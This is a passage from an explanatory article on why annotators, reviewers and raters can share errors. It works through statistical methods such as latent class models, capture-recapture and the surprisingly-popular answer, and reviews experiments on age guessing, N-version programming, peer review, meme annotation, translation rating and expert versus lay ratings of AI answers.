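| "Did you ever receive an unsatisfactory or failing grade?" | 59.0% | 45.1% |
| Worst grade received | 25.0% | 1.2% |

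The model also underestimated the false alarms of all three hearing tests by 22 to 28 percentage points. In the survey, false alarms were rare by either measure.

The survey more closely resembles a shared ceiling. A graduate who has forgotten a failing grade, or prefers not to admit it, will probably deny it on the first question and again on the third. The model cannot distinguish consistent denial from a clean record. Spencer, building on a proof by Uebersax, explains that under widely applicable conditions a latent class model in effect sorts cases into whichever groups make the error rates smallest. Its estimates of those rates are therefore likely to be too low.

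Adding the dependence to the model can still leave the estimates biased if the researcher assumes the wrong pattern, as Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*. With only a few tests, statistical checks may also fail to distinguish the right pattern from a wrong one. This is a serious limitation for annotation, where three labels per item is common.

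In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) tested some of these checks on 504,000 simulated datasets. Each had results from four diagnostic tests, two of which tended to be wrong about the same diseased patients. A model that assumed independence typically overestimated how many diseased patients these two tests detected, with a median bias of 9.4 percentage points. It also tended to underestimate how often the other two tests correctly cleared healthy patients. The most successful check detected a poor overall fit in 74% of the datasets, but it identified the correlated pair only 12% of the time and flagged the two independent tests as correlated 65% of the time. A lead who used it to look for annotators with a shared misconception might well suspect the wrong people.

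Newer models help when the researcher already knows which tests depend on one another. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found substantial improvements in that case, but had trouble getting stable estimates when the dependence was both complex and unknown. In medicine, researchers can sometimes infer the dependence from biology. For example, two HIV tests may respond to closely related antibodies, which is a good reason to expect them to fail together. To use such a model, the lead of the wasp project would need to suspect in advance that nobody on the team can recognise a velvet ant, and in that case it would be better to ask someone who can than to model the errors.

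In a later paper, summarised by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Albert and Dodd found that with gold-standard results for even a small percentage of cases, the error estimates change little when the assumed dependence changes. In annotation, those results would have to come from someone with knowledge that the annotators lack.

### Estimating how many errors reviewers missed

Reviewers who check a finished dataset will miss some errors. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, seems to offer a way to estimate how many. Suppose a researcher catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and lets them go. If 20 of the next 100 fish caught have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500 fish.

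The same reasoning works for two reviewers who look for labelling errors separately. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ errors, with $m$ found by both, the estimated total is $n_1 \times n_2 / m$.

Suppose that a dataset contains 80 wrong labels, 30 of which are beyond the ceiling that both reviewers share with the annotators. Each reviewer finds 40 of the other 50, and 32 of these are the same. Together they have found 40 + 40 − 32 = 48 errors. The formula gives

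$$\frac{40 \times 40}{32} = 50$$

so the lead concludes that only 2 errors remain, when there are 32.

The formula goes wrong because it uses the overlap to measure how thorough the reviewers are. The second reviewer found 32 of the first reviewer's 40 errors, or 80%, and the formula takes this as the share of all errors that the second reviewer found, which is actually 50%. The first reviewer's list contains only errors that someone with the pool's knowledge can recognise, so it can't be used to estimate how many errors nobody in the pool can recognise.

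The estimate is very accurate for the 50 errors the reviewers are able to find, which may make it more persuasive. A third reviewer with the same knowledge and thoroughness would probably find one or both of the remaining 2 and appear to confirm the total.

The problem also occurs when reviewers can occasionally find the difficult errors. If each reviewer had a 5% chance of noticing each of the 30 difficult errors, the formula would estimate about 54 errors in total and about 3 still unfound, but about 29 would actually remain unfound.

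### Asking annotators to reconsider their labels

Reviewers may find more errors if they can read the reasons for a label. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-round procedure designed to separate mistakes from legitimate differences of interpretation. Four annotators, most of them master's students in computational linguistics, labelled 500 pairs of short texts. They decided whether the first text makes the second true, makes it false or leaves the question open. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each.

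At least a month later, the same four people saw all 1,933 explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label. A label and its explanation were "self-validated" if the person who wrote them still accepted them, and "peer-validated" if at least two of the other three annotators did. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it for that item still accepted their own explanation.

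In one text, for example, a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement to be judged was that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the statement as true, but in the second round all four people rejected the explanation for that label, including the annotator who wrote it. Another marked the statement as false because the text mentions cents, and later withdrew that explanation, although two colleagues still found it convincing.

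The annotators withdrew 129 of the 878 different labels that the items had received. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic, rose from 0.35 for the original labels to 0.50 for the self-validated ones and 0.69 for the peer-validated ones. Agreement should rise somewhat when people remove labels that they or their colleagues reject, so these figures are weak evidence of greater accuracy. The withdrawals are more informative, because they show that people can recognise many of their own mistakes when they return to them later.

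In the same study, three trained peers who read the explanations were more useful for finding withdrawn labels than 100 crowdworkers who only voted. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how little support they had received and counted how many of the top 100 the original annotators had withdrawn. Ranking by the peers' judgments found 47, while ranking by the votes of the crowdworkers, who had labelled the same items for an earlier dataset, found 35. A random order would have found about 15.

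But this comparison counts a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later withdraws it. An annotator who doesn't know a fact in August and still doesn't know it in December will validate the same wrong label, and colleagues who don't know the fact either will pass it too. An annotator who labels a velvet ant, which is a wasp, as an ant might explain that "it has no wings and the body of an ant", and the rest of the team would find that sensible. The 500 items were also unlikely to contain shared errors, because the researchers took them from items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

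The explanations could still help someone outside the team. An entomologist who read that sentence would see the misconception immediately and could then ask for every photograph of a wingless "ant".

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

The methods described so far tend to favour whatever most of the pool believes. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method that can choose the minority's answer instead. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

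Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes and expect most others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they know Philadelphia is a tempting mistake, so they too predict many yes answers. "No" therefore receives more votes than people predicted, so the method selects it even if most people said yes.

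Suppose 100 annotators label a photograph of a velvet ant, and 30 of them know it is a wasp. The other 70 type "ant" and predict that 95% of the team will do the same. The 30 predict that 80% will type "ant". The average prediction is 90.5% for "ant" and 9.5% for "wasp". "Wasp" actually gets 30% of the votes, far more than predicted, so the method selects it even though a large majority typed "ant".

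The method relies on people who know both the right answer and the common mistake. It can go wrong if a minority is confidently mistaken and expects to be outvoted, because that minority would produce the same pattern. With only three annotators per photograph, a single slip would change the vote shares by 33 percentage points.

If none of the 100 annotators knows what a velvet ant is and they all type "ant", their predictions of how the team will answer cannot correct the error. No one can predict that more than 100% of the team will type "ant", so that answer cannot be less popular than expected.

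## Experiments in which the right answer was known

The wasp project and its error rates are hypothetical. To measure how often real people are wrong together, researchers need a task whose right answers don't depend on the people doing it. Such experiments have found shared errors in several fields, but the errors have different causes. A group has a shared bias when its mistakes lean the same way, for example when everyone guesses too low. It has a shared difficulty when everyone finds the same items hard, whatever mistakes they then make. It has a shared ceiling only when everyone lacks knowledge needed to answer correctly.

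### Guessing ages from photographs

Baledent, Mathet and colleagues (2022), in *Validity, Agreement, Consensuality and Annotated Data Quality*, asked whether good agreement between annotators means they have found the truth. They chose the task of guessing people's ages because true ages are on record, guesses vary, and nobody needs training to make them. Their questionnaire had 100 photographs of people aged three months to 97 years. Fifty-two students in their twenties took part, none of whom had worked on an annotation project before, and the analysis covers the 42 who answered every question.

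On average, the students guessed too high for young people and too low for old people. Their guesses were close for children and teenagers, but became less accurate and more scattered for people over about 30. Averaging the guesses removes much of the scatter but does not correct the tendency to guess too high or too low.

Baledent and colleagues measured each annotator's error, which they call imperfection, as

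$$\text{imperfection}(a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_{i,a} - \mu_i)^2}$$

where $x_{i,a}$ is annotator $a$'s guess for photograph $i$, $\mu_i$ is the true age and $N$ is the number of photographs. It is zero only if every guess is right, and large misses count for more than small ones.

Their measure of disagreement is the variance of the guesses for each photograph (their average squared distance from the group's mean), averaged over all the photographs. It does not use the true ages, so if everyone agrees on the age for each photograph, disagreement is zero even if those ages are wrong.

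An annotator's consensuality is the group's disagreement when that person is excluded, minus its disagreement when they are included. A positive value means that the group disagrees less when the annotator is included.

The least consensual annotator can be the most accurate, so a lead who drops that annotator may lose the only one who was right. Suppose three annotators guess that a woman of 70 is 58, 60 and 62. The variance of their guesses is about 2.7. A fourth annotator who correctly says 70 raises it to about 20.8, and so has a consensuality of about −18, by far the lowest of the four.

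The results with the students were less extreme. The five or six least accurate annotators were also nearly the least consensual, so distance from the group did identify the worst work. Among the others, consensuality was only weakly related to accuracy. Baledent and colleagues then removed the least consensual annotators one at a time. When they ranked everyone once at the start, they removed mainly poor annotators for about the first eight steps, and the best annotator was the tenth removed. When they recalculated the ranking after each removal, they removed mainly poor annotators for about 15 steps, and the best annotator stayed until the 25th. The average error of the remaining group fell at first but rose slightly after the sixteenth removal.

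The paper therefore suggests that a project without known correct answers could use consensuality to decide whose work to check first. But the ranking uses only the guesses, so it cannot detect a bias that most of the group shares.

This is evidence of a shared bias, and probably not one peculiar to these students, since earlier studies found the same tendency. But the students' own age may have contributed. Other work cited in the paper found that people judge ages close to their own more accurately and tend to pull their guesses towards their own age. The experiment did not include a group of 70-year-olds, who might have made different mistakes. Another limitation is that some photographs showed celebrities, who know how to pose and wear make-up that can mislead every annotator in the same way.

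Baledent and colleagues do not claim that their figures apply to other tasks, but they point out that one counterexample refutes a general rule that agreement guarantees accuracy. They mainly advise obtaining a partial reference, meaning the true answers for part of the dataset, as early as possible, and they call working without one "a very risky business". A lead can use a partial reference to check whether the annotators who agree with the group are also the accurate ones on that task, and use the result to decide how to treat the remaining items.

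### Confidence in a common mistake

People are usually more confident when they are right, so a project lead might ask annotators for a confidence rating with each label to help find errors. But the psychologist Asher Koriat has argued that confidence follows how common an answer is, and that it looks like a guide to accuracy because the common answer is usually correct.

*Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008) tested this with general-information questions. As expected, participants who were right were more confident than those who were wrong when most people chose the right answer. The relationship reversed when most chose the wrong answer. Koriat (2011) found the same pattern in perceptual comparisons, which do not depend on remembering a fact. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reported it across 16 experiments with two-option questions from several domains.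 A representative set of questions hides the reversal because people tend to get most of the questions right.

According to *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012), a person choosing between two answers brings to mind a sample of considerations and feels confident to the extent that they support the same answer. This confidence is in effect an estimate of how likely another sample would be to lead to the same choice. But people draw these considerations from a pool that they largely share, so if most of the pool points to the wrong answer, most people will choose that answer and feel confident in it.

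A simplified version of the model shows how the reversal happens. Annotators see a photograph of a velvet ant, and four fifths of the considerations it brings to mind favour "ant". Each annotator thinks of five of these considerations at random and chooses the answer that most of them favour.

| Answer | Share of annotators | Average support among their own considerations |
|---|---|---|
| "Ant" (wrong) | 94% | 83% |
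| "Wasp" (right) | 6% | 62% |

The few annotators who give the right answer happened to think of an unusual set of considerations, and even those considerations did not all support it. These annotators would report lower confidence than their colleagues, so a team lead who weighted labels by confidence would give the majority's wrong answer even more weight.

The reversal is an average over many people, so an annotator who had studied velvet ants could still be both right and certain. *The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat and Adiv, 2015) likewise describes confidence as a sign of how common an answer is, without ruling out that some people know the answer.

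These experiments show that people share misleading considerations, which is closer to a shared bias than to missing knowledge. A participant who chose the wrong answer to a general-information question may never have learned the right one, or may have learned it but failed to recall it. Missing knowledge is an even less likely explanation for the effect in the perceptual comparisons.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

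Software engineers have tested whether people who work separately make separate mistakes. In N-version programming, several programmers each write a version of a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and a vote selects the output most of them produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports new experiments with it now that large language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

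Multi-version programming resembles a majority vote among annotators, and the usual calculation of its benefits also assumes that errors are independent. Some early experiments could not test that assumption because the researchers counted an output as correct whenever two versions agreed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test that did not rely on agreement.

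Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that would decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million new cases and compared their output with that of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests.

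Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127.

One program failed on 323 of the million cases. A program by a student at the other university failed on 936, including all 323. By chance alone, the two programs would have failed together on less than one case on average.

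The published counts also make it possible to work out how much protection voting would have given.

| Programs in use | Cases per million in which half or more of the programs fail |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 702 |
| Three programs chosen at random, if failures were independent | About 1 |
| Three programs chosen at random, with the failures observed | About 37 |
| All 27 programs | 0 |

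Voting among three programs would still have helped a great deal, but it would have left over 30 times as many failures as the independence assumption predicts. A failure here means that at least two of the three programs failed on the same case. Each program had to produce 241 results per case, and a mistake in any of them counted as a failure, so two programs could fail on the same case in different ways. The voting procedure would then detect the conflict.

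The last row shows an important difference from the wasp project. No more than eight programs ever failed on the same case, so at least 19 were always right, and a vote of all 27 would have been right every time. The knowledge needed to avoid the errors was therefore present in the group, whatever caused them.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision, so they can give different results in borderline cases. When testing whether three points lay on a straight line, several programmers considered only one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault to a lack of understanding of numerical analysis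 and the other to a lack of understanding of geometry. They saw no ambiguity in the specification that could explain either fault.

So some of the programmers did lack knowledge. If a company had hired three of the four who trusted the cosines, that team would have had a shared ceiling, and its members could have reviewed one another's code without noticing the problem. Choosing experienced people might not have prevented this, because the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several faults that also occurred in other programs.

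The rest of the evidence points towards shared difficulty. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, they gave surprisingly similar answers. Every fault in the study had survived the 200 acceptance tests, and the paper suggests that testing may remove individual mistakes more easily than common ones, since common ones may come from misconceptions that ordinary checks do not expose.

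Knight and Leveson acknowledged that all 28 programs, including the gold one, could contain the same undetected fault. They considered this very unlikely and noted that it would only strengthen their conclusion. Such a fault would also be the clearest case of a shared ceiling in the experiment, but comparing the programs could not reveal it.

The study covers one problem, solved in programs of 327 to 1,004 lines by students who mostly had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other software. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it.

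### Errors that peer reviewers did not report

Reviewers of scientific papers, like annotation reviewers, check the work of people with training broadly similar to their own. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) tested 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, on papers in which the researchers had planted errors, so they knew what the reviewers should find. Each reviewer received three papers, and each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method.

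On average, the reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Schroter and colleagues concluded that editors should not assume reviewers will detect most major errors, particularly those about the context of a study.

Some reviewers must have found many more errors than others, though. The average for the first paper was 2.58 errors, and *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review and predatory publishers, gives the standard deviation as 1.9. The low average therefore doesn't mean that the reviewers as a group lacked the knowledge to find the rest.

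To test whether training helped, the researchers also randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report of the same trial, found that the two trained groups reported averages of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors soon after training, compared with 2.13 in the untrained group. Six months later, the advantage had gone. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

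The training covered how to appraise a randomised trial, so the temporary gain may have come from new knowledge that some reviewers then forgot. The training may instead have reminded them to look for problems they already knew about, and the reminder wore off. The averages are consistent with both explanations. Even after training, reviewers missed about six of the nine errors, perhaps because finding them required deeper knowledge or because the reviewers did not look for them.

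A reviewer in an earlier *BMJ* experiment gave one reason to doubt that they always looked. Richard Smith, the journal's former editor, had written that he sent a paper with eight planted errors to 300 reviewers and none found more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh (2015) replied in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had been one of them. She had listed three fatal flaws, advised that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered a fuller list, which the editors never requested. The experiment therefore counted her as missing errors that she may well have been able to find.

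Her explanation probably accounts for only part of the problem. In the 2008 study, reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection reported biased randomisation, the most frequently detected error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. These other reviewers had not stopped after finding a fatal flaw, though they may have read quickly, or noticed the biased randomisation and thought it unimportant.

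*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* shows more directly that many reviewers can find the same task difficult. About 238 reviewers assessed extracts from papers in a training module with fixed answers. Over 92% correctly assessed the description of how researchers had generated the random sequence for a trial, but only 32% did so for the description of how participants had moved through the trial.

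This difference in difficulty is enough to make errors coincide. If two reviewers worked independently on each extract, both would be wrong about the participants roughly 46% of the time, but about the random sequence less than 1% of the time. Across all the extracts together, their errors would be correlated, although neither reviewer had influenced the other. The hardest extract was not beyond the whole group's knowledge, since about a third of the reviewers answered correctly.

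### Finding out whether knowledge was missing

When many people miss an error, they may still have known enough to catch it. They may have been in a hurry, expected the usual answer, or not realised that anyone wanted a complete list. To show that they lacked the knowledge, an experiment has to give the same items to people who know more about the subject and compare the results.

None of the main experiments tested a better-informed group on the same task. Baledent and colleagues knew the true ages but did not ask specialists in ageing faces to guess them, so their results cannot show how much of the error came from the annotators being students and how much from the difficulty of the photographs. The gold program showed which outputs were wrong, but not what specialists in numerical analysis would have written from the same specification. Schroter and colleagues planted the errors themselves,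 so they knew what there was to find, but not how many errors a better-informed reviewer would have found under the same conditions.

The conditions matter because a specialist with an afternoon to spare would probably beat a hurried generalist even if both had the same knowledge. Both groups need the same instructions, material and time. The original group should also get a second chance, without any new information but with as much time as they want. For a set of photographs that the wasp annotators had mislabelled, the possible results would mean roughly the following:

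| Annotators on a second look | Entomologists on the same photographs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | Mostly right | The annotators were careless or rushed |
| Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | The photographs are misleading or unclear, or both groups share a bias or a gap in knowledge |
| Mostly wrong | Mostly right | The annotators lack knowledge that the entomologists have |

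The middle row leaves several possibilities open. A test of the insect itself, such as a DNA analysis, could show that both groups were wrong, but not whether anyone could have identified the species from the photograph.

Even the result in the last row could have another explanation, since entomologists may be more motivated than hired annotators or more practised at examining small insects. A further test would be to tell half of the annotators that some female wasps have no wings, explain how to recognise them, and ask everyone to label the photographs again. If the informed half then corrected its labels and the other half did not, missing knowledge would be the best explanation for the original errors.

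The wording of a hint also matters, because it can either direct attention or supply a missing fact. A peer reviewer who finds a flaw after being asked to check the randomisation already had the knowledge to recognise it. Telling an annotator that wingless wasps exist, however, supplies the fact the annotator lacked.

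## Annotation teams checked by an expert while they worked

None of the main experiments described so far gave the same items to a better-informed group. *Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) came closer. Two outsourced teams labelled persuasion techniques in memes, and an expert in argumentation re-annotated some of their finished work every week during the project.

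The annotators chose from 22 techniques, ranging from familiar ones, such as slogans and name-calling, to ones that need explaining, such as whataboutism (accusing an opponent of hypocrisy without disproving their argument). Both companies had done similar work before, and everyone on the teams had at least a bachelor's degree and very good English. In training they read guidelines, watched a video in which the expert discussed examples with annotators, and practised on memes that included several uses of every technique.

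Two annotators then worked separately on each meme. They first saw only its text and marked each technique and the words that contained it. Next they saw the whole meme and could add techniques that depended on the picture. They then met with a consolidator, discussed every label and agreed on a final list, which could drop some of their labels or add new ones.

The expert re-annotated 1,360 of the 9,000 memes the first team labelled and 301 of the 1,000 the second team labelled. Each week the expert reviewed 100 consolidated memes, wrote a report on the errors, and discussed them with the annotators and consolidators.

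### Agreement within the team and with the expert

Bassi and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa for the first team in each weekly session.

| Labels compared | Lowest and highest kappa |
|---|---|
| Individual annotators and the expert | 0.13 to 0.38 |
| Individual annotators and the consolidated labels | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Consolidated labels and the expert | 0.46 to 0.61 |

They then tested whether agreement within the team correlated with agreement with the expert, their measure of correctness. The correlations were weak and not statistically significant, and they concluded that agreement alone is not a reliable sign of correct labels.

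The correlations add little to the mathematical case for that conclusion. With 13 weekly sessions, a correlation has to be above about 0.55 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also compared weeks rather than memes, so a label that both annotators gave a meme may still have been more trustworthy than a label from only one of them. Bassi and colleagues released the individual, consolidated and expert labels, so other researchers could test this directly.

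The two meme annotators also agreed poorly with each other before their meetings, so the project is not an example of annotators confidently making the same errors. Anyone who checked their agreement would have known that the labels needed more work, whereas the lead of the wasp project saw a kappa of 0.91 and had no reason to worry.

The meetings helped considerably. The consolidated labels from the worst session were closer to the expert's than the individual labels from the best session. Two people searching a meme for 22 techniques will probably overlook different ones, and a meeting lets them combine what they noticed. This is good evidence that internal review can correct many errors when annotators make different ones.

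The consolidators also attended the expert's weekly sessions, so they may have brought some of the expert's knowledge into later meetings. But that cannot explain the whole gain, because the consolidated labels were already at 0.46 or above in the first session, before any weekly feedback. The expert, whose job was to check consolidated memes, may also have been influenced by the labels already there, which would make the team's final labels look more accurate than they were.

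### Why feedback reduced wrong labels more than missed ones

Bassi and colleagues sorted the errors in the consolidated labels into three types.

| Type of error | Meaning | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | The expert found a technique that the team had not listed | 1,102 | 55% |
| Incorrect | The team listed a technique that the expert judged absent | 706 | 35% |
| Substituted | The team and the expert marked largely the same words but named different techniques | 193 | 10% |

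The missed techniques are the most relevant to a shared ceiling, since they were still missing after two annotators and a consolidator had discussed the meme. But the totals do not separate techniques that nobody on the team had noticed from any that one annotator had found and the team then removed at the meeting.

The first team made significantly fewer errors in weeks 3 and 4 than in week 1, and also fewer over weeks 2 to 13 combined. Incorrect labels tended to come in bursts. In weeks 3 and 7, for example, the team wrongly listed repetition, loaded language (emotive wording) and thought-terminating clichés (stock phrases that discourage further thought) much more often than usual, but these errors fell quickly after the expert discussed them. Missed techniques were spread more evenly across the project, and the team overlooked loaded language, name-calling and smears throughout.

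An incorrect label gives the expert something definite to correct. If annotators mark every repeated word as "repetition", the expert can explain that the technique means repeating a message to persuade people, and the annotators can apply that explanation to every later meme. A missed smear is harder to learn from because the next one will probably use different words and a different picture, and the annotators will have to notice it unprompted while looking for 21 other techniques.

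Bassi and colleagues likewise attribute incorrect labels to misunderstood definitions, but they suggest that annotators may have missed techniques because of mental overload, lapses of attention, biases or different interpretations of a meme. Most of these causes do not involve a lack of knowledge. Annotators who had discussed name-calling for several weeks presumably knew what it was, so many of the missed cases may have been slips that the whole team happened to make.

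The evidence suggests, but doesn't establish, that the feedback worked, because no comparison team worked without it. Annotators may improve through practice alone. An unusually bad week is also likely to be followed by a better one even if nobody intervenes, and the mix of memes changed from week to week.

Since an expert's time is expensive, the paper also proposes a way to decide when the expert should step in. It assumes that if the team's error rate is $p$ and the expert discusses $Z$ errors with them, the rate falls to

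$$\frac{p}{1 + bZ}$$

where $b$ represents how quickly the team learns. In the paper's example, $b$ is 0.00046 and the team is initially wrong on 80% of its decisions. The model recommends bringing in the expert after 294 decisions, or about 80 memes. If the expert then checks 362 decisions and finds about 290 errors, the error rate should fall to 71%.

The estimated total cost, which includes a penalty for undetected errors, is 4,716 with this schedule and 5,469 with the regular visits the project used. Bassi and colleagues warn against taking the comparison literally. One reason for caution is that the formula assumes people learn equally well from every error, whereas the study's results suggest they learn less from missed techniques. The researchers plan to treat the two types of error separately in future work.

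All these results also depend on the judgment of one expert, whose labels the research team checked only informally and in part. A kappa of 0.61 with this expert might be mediocre or close to what a second expert would have achieved. To find out, researchers need several experts and several non-experts.

### Professional translators and crowd workers

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) made an earlier comparison of this kind in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They used 1,418 English passages translated into German and 2,000 Chinese passages translated into English. Each passage had ten translations, mostly by the leading systems in a 2020 machine-translation competition but including two or three by humans. Crowd workers and professional translators rated the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6.

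| Translation | Average from crowd workers | Average from professionals |
|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | |
| Highest-rated human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Paraphrased human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Highest-rated machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Lowest-rated machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |
| **Chinese to English** | | |
| Highest-rated human translation | 5.09 | 4.34 |
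| Other human translation | 5.03 | 4.29 |
| Highest-rated machine translation | 5.11 | 4.03 |
| Lowest-rated machine translation | 4.83 | 3.89 |

The professionals rated every human translation above every machine translation. The crowd workers ranked one human translation from Chinese seventh out of ten. They also rated the paraphrased German translation, in which linguists had changed the wording and sentence structure as much as possible, below two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate.

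The crowd's averages also lie much closer together. Random differences between raters should largely cancel out over more than a thousand passages, so the crowd workers as a group probably missed many of the differences that the professionals saw. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes an earlier project that found a similar leniency across 11 languages, where crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little.

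Shared leniency is not quite the same as a shared ceiling, though, and each passage had only one crowd rating on this scale, so the crowd workers' agreement with one another cannot be measured. When another group of professionals marked individual errors in the same translations, they agreed only partly. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of these raters of about 0.58 for German and 0.41 for Chinese.

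### Specialists and non-specialists rating the same AI answers

If non-specialists share a knowledge ceiling, they should agree well with one another but poorly with specialists, and the specialists should also agree among themselves. Several recent studies have data that could show this pattern, though few measured all three kinds of agreement.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied replies that the language model GPT-5.6 wrote to Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice. The raters were 94 American adults without specialist training and two people with clinical training. They judged how far each reply soothed the user, offered another way of seeing the situation (reframing), and agreed with the user's view of what had happened and who was to blame (endorsement). Endorsement can be hard to notice in a reply that is mainly warm and sympathetic.

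*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a study in which 28 specialists from postgraduate creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated non-specialists compared pairs of short passages. Each pair had one passage by an AI model and one by a trained writer, both imitating a well-known author. In one condition, the model received only instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on that author's complete works.

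Two other studies compared experts with non-specialists but left out agreement among the non-specialists. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reanalysed ratings of machine-written news summaries by experts and crowd workers. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts and a group of crowd workers answer 21 questions about supportive conversations. Humans wrote the supportive messages, so the study does not test AI answers, but its task is very similar to the one in Chi and colleagues.

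| Study and question | Among specialists | Among non-specialists | Between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues, soothing | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Same study, reframing | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Same study, endorsement | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, style, model given instructions | 0.58 | 0.10 | – |
| Same study, quality, model given instructions | 0.41 | 0.08 | – |
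| Same study, style, fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.26 | – |
| Same study, quality, fine-tuned model | 0.67 | 0.12 | – |
| *Rating Roulette*, several qualities of a summary | 0.40 to 0.80 | – | 0.25 at most |
| Kumar and colleagues, median of 21 questions | 0.58 | – | 0.33 |

The studies used different agreement statistics, so small differences between rows mean little. Kumar and colleagues give the last figure as 0.33 in their results but 0.20 in their discussion. The values they list for the individual questions have a median of 0.33.

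The specialists usually agreed with one another moderately or strongly, which fits the expected pattern fairly well, but the non-specialists do not fit it. Where researchers measured the non-specialists' agreement, it was very low, which suggests scattered judgments rather than a shared mistake. On endorsement, the average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating about as well as the two experts agreed with each other. Averages are steadier than individual ratings, so this comparison favors the lay raters, but as a group they evidently knew something about endorsement.

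Even when overall agreement is low, nearly every non-specialist could still get particular items wrong. Chi and colleagues examined 30 cases in which both experts had identified a form of endorsement. Each reply had about three lay raters, and the majority missed 12 of the 30 cases, or 40%. Three people who each missed 43% of the cases independently would produce almost the same result, so it doesn't by itself show a shared blind spot. Counting the cases that all three missed would test for one more directly. Independent errors would produce only two or three of these among the 30, so a much higher number would suggest a shared cause.

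The crowd workers in Kumar and colleagues' study shared a bias but also disagreed with one another. Their average ratings were higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. But when one supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive, only one of four crowd workers agreed with the experts. The other three took it respectively as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, and showing understanding.

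In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*, ten Italian adults judged every one of ChatGPT's answers trustworthy, the closest any of these groups came to unanimity. The experts were less uniform, with average accuracy scores ranging from 3.7 to 4.3 across the scenarios. But trusting an answer is different from grading its accuracy, and the average scores do not show how many answers contained errors.

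Non-specialists are sometimes stricter than specialists. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, specialists in inflammatory bowel disease rated the accuracy of answers by ChatGPT and humans at 4.44 out of 5 on average, while other clinicians rated it at 3.96. The other clinicians may have marked down correct answers because they were less sure of the subject.

Specialists can also disagree with one another and still reach the same overall conclusion as non-specialists. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, the five physicians' agreement on individual ratings was only 0.11, but both physicians and patients most often ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Google Search last.

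### Better knowledge or different preferences

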